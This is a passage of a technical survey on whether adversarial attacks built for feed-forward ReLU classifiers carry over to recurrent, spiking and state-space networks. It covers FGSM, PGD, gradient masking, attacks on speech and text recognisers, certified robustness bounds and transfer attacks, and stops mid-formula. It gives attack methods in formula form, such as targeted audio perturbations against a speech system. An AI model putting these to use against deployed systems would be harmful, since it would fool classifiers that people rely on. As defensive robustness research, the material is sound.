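# Do attacks on feed-forward ReLU networks carry over to recurrent and brain-like networks?

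## Feed-forward ReLU classifiers, the known attacks on them, and what loops and memory change

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph of an object that the network labels correctly. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the network labels it as a different object with high confidence. Researchers have studied this effect intensively since about 2014, along with attacks that plant hidden triggers in a network during training and attacks that copy a network by querying it. Most of this work used feed-forward classifiers, in which signals pass once from input to output, so the same input always gives the same answer.

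Brains are not feed-forward, and neither are many artificial networks. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next. Some vision models send signals from later layers back to earlier ones, and spiking networks are built from units that imitate nerve cells and communicate in brief pulses. The output of such networks can depend on their earlier activity. An attack designed for a feed-forward classifier may still work on them, may fail because the network is robust to it, or may fail only because the attacker applied it badly. Telling these outcomes apart first requires understanding why the attacks work so well on feed-forward classifiers.

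### A patchwork of linear functions

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most common nonlinear step in feed-forward classifiers. It is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants and applies the ReLU to every result. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

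An active ReLU copies its input and an inactive one outputs zero, so for any fixed set of active units, the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A different set of active units gives a different sum. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its function is made of flat pieces that join continuously.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from two inputs, x and y, using two hidden layers of three units each. At the input (1, 2), both hidden layers output 1, 2 and 0, and the final sum is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The same four units are active wherever x is positive and y is larger than x, and the network outputs −x throughout that region. At (3, 2), one of the four is inactive and the output is −y. Seven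 such patterns of active and inactive units cover the whole plane.

A classifier of useful size has far more pieces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes each piece as the intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the pieces exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even with a single hidden layer. But an attacker doesn't need to map every piece. The gradient at any input gives the exact slope of the local piece, and backpropagation, which training already uses, computes it in one backward pass.

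### Why small changes add up

Take a single linear score, w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, and let an attacker change each coordinate by at most ε. The best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

and no other permitted change does better. If the weights have average size m, the rise is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs, although no single input has moved by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 7.84. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel: if the weights are all equally large, the typical shift is εm√n, here only 0.28. Good performance on noisy images is thus weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

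Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this sum at the centre of their explanation of the whole phenomenon. They tested it first on a truly linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For a deep network they replaced the weights by the gradient of the loss L, the number that measures how wrong the network is and that training drives down. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

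x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. With the same ε, this one step made a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like a ReLU network, misclassify 89.4% of test digits.

FGSM trusts the slope at the starting point for the whole journey. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and measures the slope afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

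x^(k+1) = Π( x^k + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^k, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back into the set of permitted changes around the original input. Under a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients will rarely do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence that trains networks on the adversarial examples PGD produces. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under attack.

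*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured a limit of the linear explanation by computing every linear piece of a network along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the simple linear account predicts that both ends lie on one piece. Gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. The linear explanation therefore shows why a quick first guess at a harmful direction is so often good enough, but it does not describe what happens along the path, which is also a reason to prefer PGD.

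The argument does not depend on the network being feed-forward. Goodfellow and colleagues list the LSTM, a widely used recurrent unit, alongside the ReLU as designs that behave "in very linear ways" because linearity makes training easier.

### Three vulnerabilities and what the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an attack on a finished network. A backdoor is planted earlier, by tampering with the training data or the weights. The network then behaves normally until an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, which makes it give the answer the attacker picked. In weight recovery, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the network's parameters. The creases between the flat pieces help, since each crease marks where a unit switches on or off. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, sort attacks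 along the same lines, and class reverse-engineering parameters as a threat to the model's confidentiality and a wrong answer as a failure of integrity.

Any claim that an attack works, or that a network resists it, needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out the usual choices in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the top label, and may be limited to a certain number of queries. Usually, the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Carlini and colleagues defend this constraint as a well-defined research problem but call it highly limited as a picture of real threats.

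For a network with memory, this description must also include which moments of the input stream the attacker controls, whether the attacker knows the internal state when the attack begins, and whether the network restarts from a known state between queries. A budget of ε per pixel allows much more change when it applies to every frame of a video than when it applies to one photograph, so two studies that both report "ε = 0.03" may have tested attackers with very different capabilities.

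### Two meanings of "transfer"

The question whether an attack "transfers" from one architecture to another has two readings, with different answers.

Method transfer means that an attack procedure works when someone runs it afresh on the new network. For example, PGD computes the recurrent network's own gradients and uses them to find an adversarial example for it. In example transfer, the attacker computes an altered image on one network and shows it to another, whose weights the attacker may not know. Early work found example transfer to be common among feed-forward models. Goodfellow and colleagues took one ordinary and one adversarially trained maxout network and swapped their adversarial examples. Those made on the ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, and the rate in the other direction was 40.9%. Serban and colleagues report that images made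 to fool deep networks can also fool kernel methods, which work very differently.

Neither kind implies the other. Two networks may both be vulnerable to PGD but in different directions, so that an image made for one does not fool the other. PGD can also fail on a network because the network's gradients are useless, while examples made for a similar network succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing any defence that seems strong with such examples.

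### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

In that second situation, called gradient masking, gradients mislead or vanish, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to several causes. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or it may add randomness, which makes each gradient a noisy sample. It may also run a network repeatedly, feeding each result back in as the next input. This is equivalent to a very deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode. Recurrent networks contain the same kind of loop, so they can mask their gradients even when nobody intended a defence.

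Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and each is something that should not happen if the attack is doing its job:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones, although the iterative attack could have taken the same step.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs, although it could replace the image by one of another class.
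- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- A larger permitted change brings no more success.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and the other partially.

The five signs can reveal that a defence relies on gradient obfuscation, but their absence does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a method that injects learned noise into a network's weights and shows none of the signs. In one comparison, the noise appeared to raise an adversarially trained image classifier's accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at every attack step, accuracy fell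 to 44.5%, lower than that of the network without noise.

In each case, an adaptive attack, one redesigned for the particular system under test, exposed the problem. Carlini and colleagues explain why only such an attack is a fair test. Existing attacks and their default settings were developed on existing networks, and a change of architecture is likely to make them fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The defender also has to make it credible that no attack works, since a single working attack refutes the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences even though their designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks, since no single strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen.

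Recent work gives no reason to relax the standard. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review that includes a testing tool, still finds no unified procedure for detecting masked gradients across different kinds of system. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that tests with fixed attacks also overstated how well defences prevent the reconstruction of training data. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training holds up against adaptive attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other kinds of change.

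Resistance to FGSM, or even to PGD with standard settings, is therefore weak evidence that a recurrent or brain-like network is robust. The attack may have failed only because it wasn't adapted to that kind of network.

### What a loop changes

Two functions describe a recurrent network:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)
y_t = g(h_t)

The internal state h is the set of numbers the network carries from one step to the next. At each step, f computes the new state from the old state and the current input, and g computes the output from the new state. If f does not use the old state, the network is feed-forward. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) accordingly treats feed-forward networks as a special case of recurrent networks, the case without cycles. In vision models, the cycles come from lateral connections, which send a layer's activity back to the same layer, and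 feedback connections, which send it to an earlier layer.

The same equations cover situations that differ a good deal for an attacker. In the simplest, the network receives one photograph, cycles several times on that fixed input and then answers. One such model, described by van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, keeps cycling until it reaches a set level of confidence, so hard images take longer. If every run starts from the same state and involves no randomness, the answer is still a fixed function of the photograph, and a run of known length can be unrolled into an ordinary deep network.

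When a network keeps its state from one input to the next, as in speech or video processing, its answer at time t depends on x_1, x_2, …, x_t and on the initial state. Someone who knows only x_t may be unable to predict that answer, and an attacker can change it by tampering with an earlier input.

A loop can also run through the outside world, in which case the network itself need not be recurrent. Sotoudeh and Thakur analyse a feed-forward ReLU network that advises a pilot how to turn away from another aircraft. If the pilot follows the advice, the positions of the two aircraft change, and the new positions are the next input. Similarly, a language model can take its own output as input. Each word it produces is added to the text from which it computes the next word, so a single altered word can influence everything after it, even if each pass through the network is feed-forward.

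### Fixed points, hysteresis and a latch made of ReLUs

Whether an early input has a lasting effect depends on the dynamics of the network's state. Under a constant input, a fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and it is an attractor if nearby states move towards it as the update repeats. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) defines the basin of attraction as the set of starting states that lead to a given attractor. A system with several attractors is multistable, and a passing input or a burst of noise can push it from one basin into another.

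A multistable system can show hysteresis, meaning that its output depends on how the input reached its present value. The term comes from the study of magnets and materials under load. *Neural Network-Based Modeling of Hysteretic Systems* (2026) explains that no formula of the form y(t) = F[x(t)] can describe such a system, because one value of x can correspond to more than one value of y. The model needs either past values as extra inputs or a memory of its own.

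Very little machinery is needed to get there. Let one number s be the whole state of a network, with the update

s_{t+1} = c(2s_t + x_t − 0.5), where c(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

The function c is built from two ReLUs. It gives 0 for negative z, z itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger. When the input x is 0, the state s = 0 leads to c(−0.5) = 0, and s = 1 leads to c(1.5) = 1, so both states are fixed points. Both are also attractors. A third fixed point at s = 0.5 is unstable, because the factor 2 doubles every deviation until the state reaches 0 or 1. A start at 0.6 leads to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, and a start at 0.4 leads to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0.

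With a constant input x, the state 0 reproduces itself as long as x − 0.5 is not positive, and the state 1 as long as 1.5 + x is at least 1. So the unit switches on when the input stays above 0.5 and switches off when it stays below −0.5. Anywhere between those thresholds it keeps the state it had. A slow sweep of the input shows the consequence:

| Input held at | Successive states | Final state |
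|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 … | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 … | 1 |
| −0.6 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 … | 0 |

The input is 0 in three of the rows, but the answers in those rows are 0, 1 and 0, in that order. Electronic engineers call this kind of device a latch. Whether an input switches the state depends on its duration as well as its size. One step at 0.6 raises the state only to 0.1, and it drops back as soon as the input returns to 0. Three steps at 0.6 raise it past 0.5, after which it completes the switch even if the input returns to 0. A single-step pulse has to exceed 1 to switch the state.

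The latch's memory depends on the strength of the loop as well as its presence. If the factor 2 is replaced by 0.5, each update at least halves the distance between any two states, whatever the input. The update is then a contraction, so old differences fade and each constant input has exactly one resting state. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes the same switch in a model of a nerve cell, where the number of stable states changes between one and two when a feedback parameter crosses 1. The memory also depends on the ceiling in c. Depannemaecker, d'Hollande and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamical memory with only one spiking neuron*, point out that a plain ReLU neuron that excites itself has only an unstable balance point, beyond which activity runs away, and that saturation supplies the stable active state. In the latch, the second ReLU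 supplies the saturation.

With a constant input, the latch belongs to the family of ReLU recurrent networks that Eisenmann and colleagues analyse, all of which are piecewise linear in their state. Other neuron models also latch. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) finds hysteresis in a single artificial neuron with a self-connection. Depannemaecker and colleagues simulated one spiking neuron that received a steady current too weak to make it fire. A brief extra pulse started it firing, and it kept firing after the pulse ended until the current was removed for 250 milliseconds. They then built the neuron as an electronic circuit and measured the same hysteresis loop.

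The latch is hard to attack using gradients, but that does not make it safe. At s = 0 and x = 0 the argument of c is −0.5, where c is flat, so the derivative of the next state with respect to the input is exactly zero. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD from the same starting point, even with a permitted change of 0.6. Yet an input held at 0.6 flips the unit in four steps, and about one in twelve constant inputs drawn at random from between −0.6 and 0.6 lies above the threshold. Random search therefore succeeds where the gradient fails, which is one of the five warning signs. The sloping part of c causes the opposite problem, because each further step there doubles the effect of an earlier change. After ten steps on the slope, the derivative would have grown about a thousandfold.

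## Unrolling a loop in time and why gradient attacks carry over

FGSM and PGD need only a network's gradient with respect to its input. Backpropagation computes that gradient layer by layer, working backwards from the output. In a recurrent network, the loop leads this backward path back to where it started. To train such networks, researchers in the late 1980s wrote the loop out as a chain, with one copy of the network per time step. An attacker can use the same chain to compute the gradient.

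### From a loop to a stack of layers

Let a recurrent network with the update h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) start from a known state h_0, run for T steps and then give the answer g(h_T). Substituting each state into the next gives

h_1 = f(h_0, x_1)
h_2 = f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2)
h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)

and so on up to h_T. The only state left on the right-hand side is h_0, which is a constant, so the last line describes a feed-forward network with T layers. All the layers share one set of weights, and each layer receives its own piece of the input, but the chain rule works as usual. If f consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, the unrolled network is piecewise linear in the whole sequence x_1, …, x_T.

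Some familiar feed-forward networks are already close to being unrolled recurrent networks. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, which are very deep image classifiers with connections that skip layers. A residual network is formally equivalent to a recurrent one if the right weights are tied together, and networks trained under that constraint performed about as well as unconstrained ones. Many published attacks on image classifiers therefore targeted networks that would be equivalent to recurrent ones if those weights were tied.

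The equivalence has three conditions. The number of steps must be finite, which excludes networks that an equilibrium solver runs to a resting point. The starting state must be known, since otherwise the attacker faces a different feed-forward network for each possible h_0. And f must be differentiable, at least almost everywhere, for the attacker to get a gradient. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that, in practice, the unrolled network can be too deep to build, whereas the recurrent one reuses its connections on every cycle. An attacker doesn't have to build the unrolled network, but must store or recompute T states.

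Even when all three conditions hold, we can't tell from the equivalence how robust the resulting deep network is. The attack may be hard to carry out, or may need a much larger change than it would on an ordinary classifier.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

Let B_t be the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to x_t, and J_t the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to h_{t−1}. Such matrices are called Jacobians. A small change in x_t first passes through B_t into the state. Every later update multiplies it by another J. For a loss L computed from the final state, the chain rule gives

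∂L/∂x_t = (∂L/∂h_T) · J_T · J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1} · B_t

If the network looks at one photograph x for all T steps, x enters at every layer and the contributions add up:

∇ₓL = Σ_{t=1…T} (∂L/∂h_T) · J_T ⋯ J_{t+1} · B_t

In the term for t = T, no J appears. Backpropagation through time computes all the terms in one backward sweep. It starts with δ_T = ∂L/∂h_T, obtains each earlier vector from δ_{t−1} = δ_t J_t, and reads off the gradient at each step as δ_t B_t. Training uses the same vectors δ_t to adjust the weights. An attacker uses them to adjust the input, and FGSM becomes

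x_t′ = x_t + ε · sign(δ_t B_t)

To first order, this raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of every δ_t B_t. Small changes add up in a feed-forward classifier through the same kind of sum, but here it runs over time steps as well as pixels. Anyone who has the weights and could train a recurrent network by gradient descent can therefore also run FGSM or PGD on it. How well these attacks work depends on the long product of Jacobians, which can vanish or explode and so mask the gradient.

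### How an error grows or fades

The simplest case has a single number as its state and no nonlinearity:

h_t = a · h_{t−1} + w · x

Suppose the attacker adds the same error ε to x at every step. The error in the state is wε after one step, wε(1 + a) after two, and after T steps

wε · (1 + a + a² + … + a^{T−1}) = wε · (1 − a^T) / (1 − a)

for any a other than 1. If the attacker can change only the first input, the error is wε · a^{T−1}. After 50 steps the two attackers have achieved very different things:

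| Loop strength a | Error ε at every step | Error ε at the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2wε | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ wε |
| 0.9 | about 10wε | about 0.006wε |
| 1 | 50wε | wε |
| 1.1 | about 1,160wε | about 107wε |

The table overstates the danger in one respect. The loop multiplies a constant clean input by the same factor as a constant error, so the error makes up the same share of the state after 50 steps as after one. The attacker gains when the loop amplifies the error more than the ordinary signal. At a = 0.9, an error of size ε whose sign varies at random from step to step typically shifts the state by only 2.3wε, against 10wε for an error that keeps its sign. At a = −0.9, a constant error nearly cancels itself, and the attacker has to alternate the sign to reach 10wε. In both cases, the attacker can find the right sign for each step from the sign of the gradient at that step.

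A state with many components can change in many directions, and the loop may shrink changes in most directions while stretching them in a few. Growth like that in the last row can't continue for long if the network's units saturate, but a decision may flip well before they do.

### What contraction guarantees and what it costs

The case a < 1 generalises to nonlinear networks. Suppose that one update always reduces the distance between two states to at most q times what it was, with q below 1, and that a change of size ε in the input moves the next state by at most bε. Let e_t be the distance between the attacked state and the clean one. Then

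e_t ≤ q · e_{t−1} + b · ε

With a shared starting state, e_0 = 0, and applying the inequality T times gives

e_T ≤ bε · (1 + q + … + q^{T−1}) < bε / (1 − q)

This limit holds for sequences of any length and for every attack within the budget. If no class score changes by more than c times the change in the state, a winning score that leads by more than 2cbε/(1 − q) stays ahead. Uncertainty about the starting state adds at most q^T · e_0, which shrinks toward zero as T grows.

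The same inequality applies to changes that should affect the output, such as a different word early in a sentence. After k further steps, the effect of that word on the state is at most q^k times its original size. For q = 0.9 and 50 steps, at most about 0.5% of it remains. The number 1/(1 − q) therefore limits the accumulated error and is also roughly the number of steps over which the network retains information. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the memory from about 10 steps to about 100, but also raises the limit on the error tenfold.

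That limitation comes from this particular guarantee, not from robustness in general. The latch from the previous section is not a contraction and stores one bit indefinitely, yet no input error below 0.5 around x = 0 can change that bit.

### The first attacks on recurrent text and speech models

Cycles block the direct use of the chain rule, so in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) unrolled the network. They noted that FGSM needs no modification if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM on a network with recurrent connections, a type of deep Boltzmann machine that classified fixed-size inputs.

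Text was harder to attack because words are not continuous. The target was an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word in a 10,000-word dictionary by 128 numbers. The attack used the Jacobian of the unrolled network to find the direction in which each of a word's 128 numbers should move to change the label. It then replaced that word with the dictionary word that came closest to moving all the numbers in those directions, and repeated this word by word until the label flipped. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words.

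This result shows that the method works, but it provides little evidence about subtle attacks. The procedure replaced about one word in eight without regard for grammar or meaning, and turned one negative review into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The classifier was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training reviews and 78.21% on new ones, and the attack figures come from the training reviews. A second experiment used a small recurrent network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. By changing mainly steps 4 and 6 of the input, the attack altered steps 5 and 8 of the output, which an attack on a network without memory could not do. Papernot and colleagues showed this for one example and left measurement to later work.

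Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which splits a recording into 50 frames per second and feeds them to an LSTM. Under their much stricter test, an attack succeeded only if the system produced a chosen sentence with every letter correct. Earlier researchers had succeeded only with targets that sounded similar to the original, and had concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

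DeepSpeech met the conditions for unrolling because its state starts at zero and every stage, including the sound processing before the LSTM, is differentiable. Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the whole system and adjusted the whole recording at once, up to 5,000 times. They minimised the energy of the added noise plus a penalty equal to the negative log of the target sentence's total probability, summed over all the ways of spreading its letters across the frames. Whenever the system transcribed the altered recording as the target sentence, they lowered the permitted loudness of the noise and continued.

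The attack succeeded on all 100 recordings tested, with ten random target sentences for each. On average, the peak of the added noise was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude. Producing one example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Each extra letter in the target required about 0.1 decibels more noise. Longer recordings were easier to attack, as expected if the effects of small changes add up over time. The method also made the network transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech, but this required louder noise, at 20 decibels below the music.

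These attacks were white-box, and the altered file went into the system without passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Qin, Carlini and colleagues hid the noise under louder sounds that mask it for human listeners, and still made the system transcribe every full-sentence target (*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2019). They also created examples that survived simulated room distortions.

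### Attacking while the input is still arriving

Unrolling has a practical drawback for the attacker, who must have the entire sequence before computing the first change. That rules out tampering with live speech. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this by treating the network as a machine to be steered. The state h is the machine's position, the perturbation d is the control signal, and the attacker chooses a function V(h) that grows as the state moves away from the region where the correct answer lies. At each step, the attacker applies

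d = α · sign(∇V(h) · ∂f/∂x)

where α is the permitted size. This is FGSM with a horizon of one step. It uses only the current input and the current state, so the cost per step is constant. The steps still depend on one another, because each perturbation changes the state from which the attacker computes the next.

An attacker who sees the whole sequence and finds the best perturbation can always do at least as well as a greedy one, but how much better has to be measured by experiment. Deka and colleagues compared the two attacks on a small network that sorts sine waves by period, using standard optimal-control software to compute the optimal one. In their worked example, the greedy perturbation changed sign at about the same moments as the optimal one and fooled the network just as well.

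In a larger test, a recurrent network read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy on 10,000 images fell from 96% to 61% when each pixel could change by 0.05, to 30% at 0.1 and to 13% at 0.2. On motion-sensor recordings of six activities, the attack changed the label of every "sitting" and "standing" signal tested but only 21% of the "lying down" signals.

The control view also yields a limit on the damage. The distance between the attacked and the clean trajectory at time t is at most a constant times

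γ(t) · exp(∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

where β is the size of the state Jacobian and γ collects the direct effects of the perturbed inputs. The input weights thus enter linearly and the recurrent weights exponentially, as w and a did in the one-number example. Since β is never negative, this bound cannot shrink with time even if the network is contracting. Deka and colleagues therefore also use a finer quantity that can take either sign, and derive a condition under which two trajectories keep separating after the perturbation stops. For networks of tanh units, it requires each unit to excite itself strongly compared with what it receives from the others, much like the latch. It can hold only in part of the state space, however, because tanh states lie between −1 and 1 and can't separate indefinitely.

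### Why certified bounds loosen with the number of steps

A successful attack produces a change that fools the network, which puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest such change. A certificate puts a lower limit on it by proving that no change up to a certain size fools the network.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) produced the first such certificates for general recurrent networks, including LSTMs. It encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines, or between two planes where gates multiply each other. It then works backwards from the output to the first step, replacing each nonlinear function with one of its lines or planes. This leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose worst case is easy to compute exactly. The input is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score. A binary search finds the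 largest ε for which this holds.

The slack comes from bounding the ReLU between two lines. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives the formula for a ReLU whose input may lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0. Both lines have slope u/(u − l), and the vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l). For an input between −1 and 1, the gap is 0.5, although a ReLU gives only one output for each input. The gap widens the range of possible states at the next step, which moves l and u further apart and makes the next gap larger.

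Ko and colleagues' results for networks with 64 hidden units, which read handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 slices, show the effect. The sizes are average changes per pixel:

| Steps | Certified safe up to | Attack succeeds at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0219 | 0.296 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.266 | 20 |
| 14 | 0.0087 | 0.327 | 38 |

The size at which the attack succeeds barely changes, while the certified size falls by more than half. Most of that fall is therefore probably due to the proof method rather than the networks, although the attack may also have become less effective on longer sequences.

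The same ambiguity affects what we can learn about individual steps from certificates. Ko and colleagues found smaller certified changes for the early points of a pen stroke than for the late ones, and attributed this to the early points' greater influence on the shape of the digit. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for slices of images but attributes it to approximation error, which builds up over more steps when it enters early. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a certificate alone.

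Ryou and colleagues tightened the planes by computing several candidates for each operation and learning the best mixture for each input. At ε = 0.01 they certified 91% of digits read in four slices, but only 63% of those read in seven. They also certified speech classifiers for the first time, including 46% of recordings for a network that recognised 35 spoken words, against noise 100 decibels below the signal. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, on a different and much larger system, used noise 31 decibels below the signal. The two results don't show whether attacks would succeed in the wide range between those levels.

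*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) reduces the slack by choosing pairs of planes that enclose as little volume and surface area as possible. Lin and Hong instead pick an influential unit whose input range includes zero and treat the positive and negative parts of that range as separate cases. A ReLU is exactly linear in each case. In their example, the correct class is guaranteed to score at least 0.18, but a rival could score up to 0.21. After one split, the correct class's minimum is above the rival's maximum in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), which proves the input safe.

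The number of splits grows exponentially if every unit needs one, so Lin and Hong set a limit. For tanh networks with 64 units, refinement made 30 of 50 failed certificates succeed at 8 steps, 15 at 12 steps, 11 at 24 steps and 4 at 32 steps.

### State-space models and inputs of unlimited length

Unrolling also means that a proof takes more computation as the input gets longer, which is a drawback for models that read long documents. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ask when a method that needs much less computation can work for inputs of any length. The method stores only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state and updates these limits as each word arrives.

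The computed limits can grow even when the network contracts. Their example has a state of two numbers that each update rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks to 85% of its length. Under a constant error budget, the true state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero. But the two pairs of limits describe a square, and a rotated square needs a larger upright square around it. Each update therefore enlarges the limits by a factor of 1.2, and after 50 steps they allow an error of about 23,000ε. Trained LSTMs and GRUs, a related gated design, behaved similarly. Along a typical film review, the networks contracted while the computed limits grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

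State-space models such as Mamba avoid the problem. Each component of Mamba's state follows h_t = a_t · h_{t−1} + u_t. The network computes both u_t and a_t, which lies between 0 and 1, from the input. This is the one-number example with a variable loop strength. The recurrence doesn't rotate the state, so it adds no slack itself, and the limits settle at a width proportional to 1/(1 − a). The network's other operations still add a lot of slack. In models not trained for robustness, a certificate valid for any number of repetitions of a preceding text covered at most 0.5% of documents.

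Certified training, which penalises a network for wide limits, changed this, but the networks remembered less. Xie and Alanwar trained small two-layer models to classify film reviews whose words an attacker could replace with synonyms. They also capped each component's memory at about 512 words. A simplified gated network called minGRU reached 83.7% accuracy, and its certificate held for 72.2% of documents regardless of how many times the preceding text was repeated. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. After 4,096 neutral words, the certified models with the cap retained no detectable trace of the earlier document, as the contraction bound suggests.

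The length of the training examples also matters. Mamba and minGRU scale each incoming signal by roughly 1 − a, so a component with a = 0.999 absorbs only a thousandth of a constant error per step. It has absorbed 5% of the error after 50 steps and more than 99% after 5,000. Training that measures robustness only on short inputs can therefore reduce its penalty by slowing such components down, without making the network any less vulnerable on long inputs. In Xie and Alanwar's first study, Mamba and minGRU models trained in the standard way on documents of up to 512 words lost their certificates for unlimited contexts. Components with memories longer than 512 words accounted for most of the failures.

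## Whether adversarial examples made on one architecture fool another

An attacker who lacks a network's weights can't compute its gradients, with or without unrolling, but can make adversarial examples on a similar network, called the surrogate or source, and try them on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) counts this as a transfer attack only if the attacker sends the target no queries while making the examples. If examples transfer between feed-forward and recurrent networks, the attacker doesn't need to know which kind the target is.

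### Shared features and aligned gradients

Networks trained on the same task and data tend to learn the same patterns. Some of these patterns are fragile, meaning that a tiny change to the input can create or erase them. The first account of transfer is that an adversarial example fools two networks because it creates or erases a fragile pattern that both use.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with targeted examples, which are made so that a network assigns one particular wrong class. If a second network also assigns that class, the two probably use similar information in a similar way. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network, caused a vision transformer (ViT) to assign the target class for only 3.9% of images, with changes of up to 16/255 of the pixel range. The rate was 33.4% when the examples were made on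 a ResNet-50 that adversarial training had made slightly robust. They conclude that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, whereas two ordinary networks may have few features in common.

The second account looks at gradients. Let s be the gradient of the source's loss and g the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. FGSM on the source changes each input number by ε · sign(s_i). To first order, the target's loss then rises by

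ε · Σ sign(s_i) · g_i

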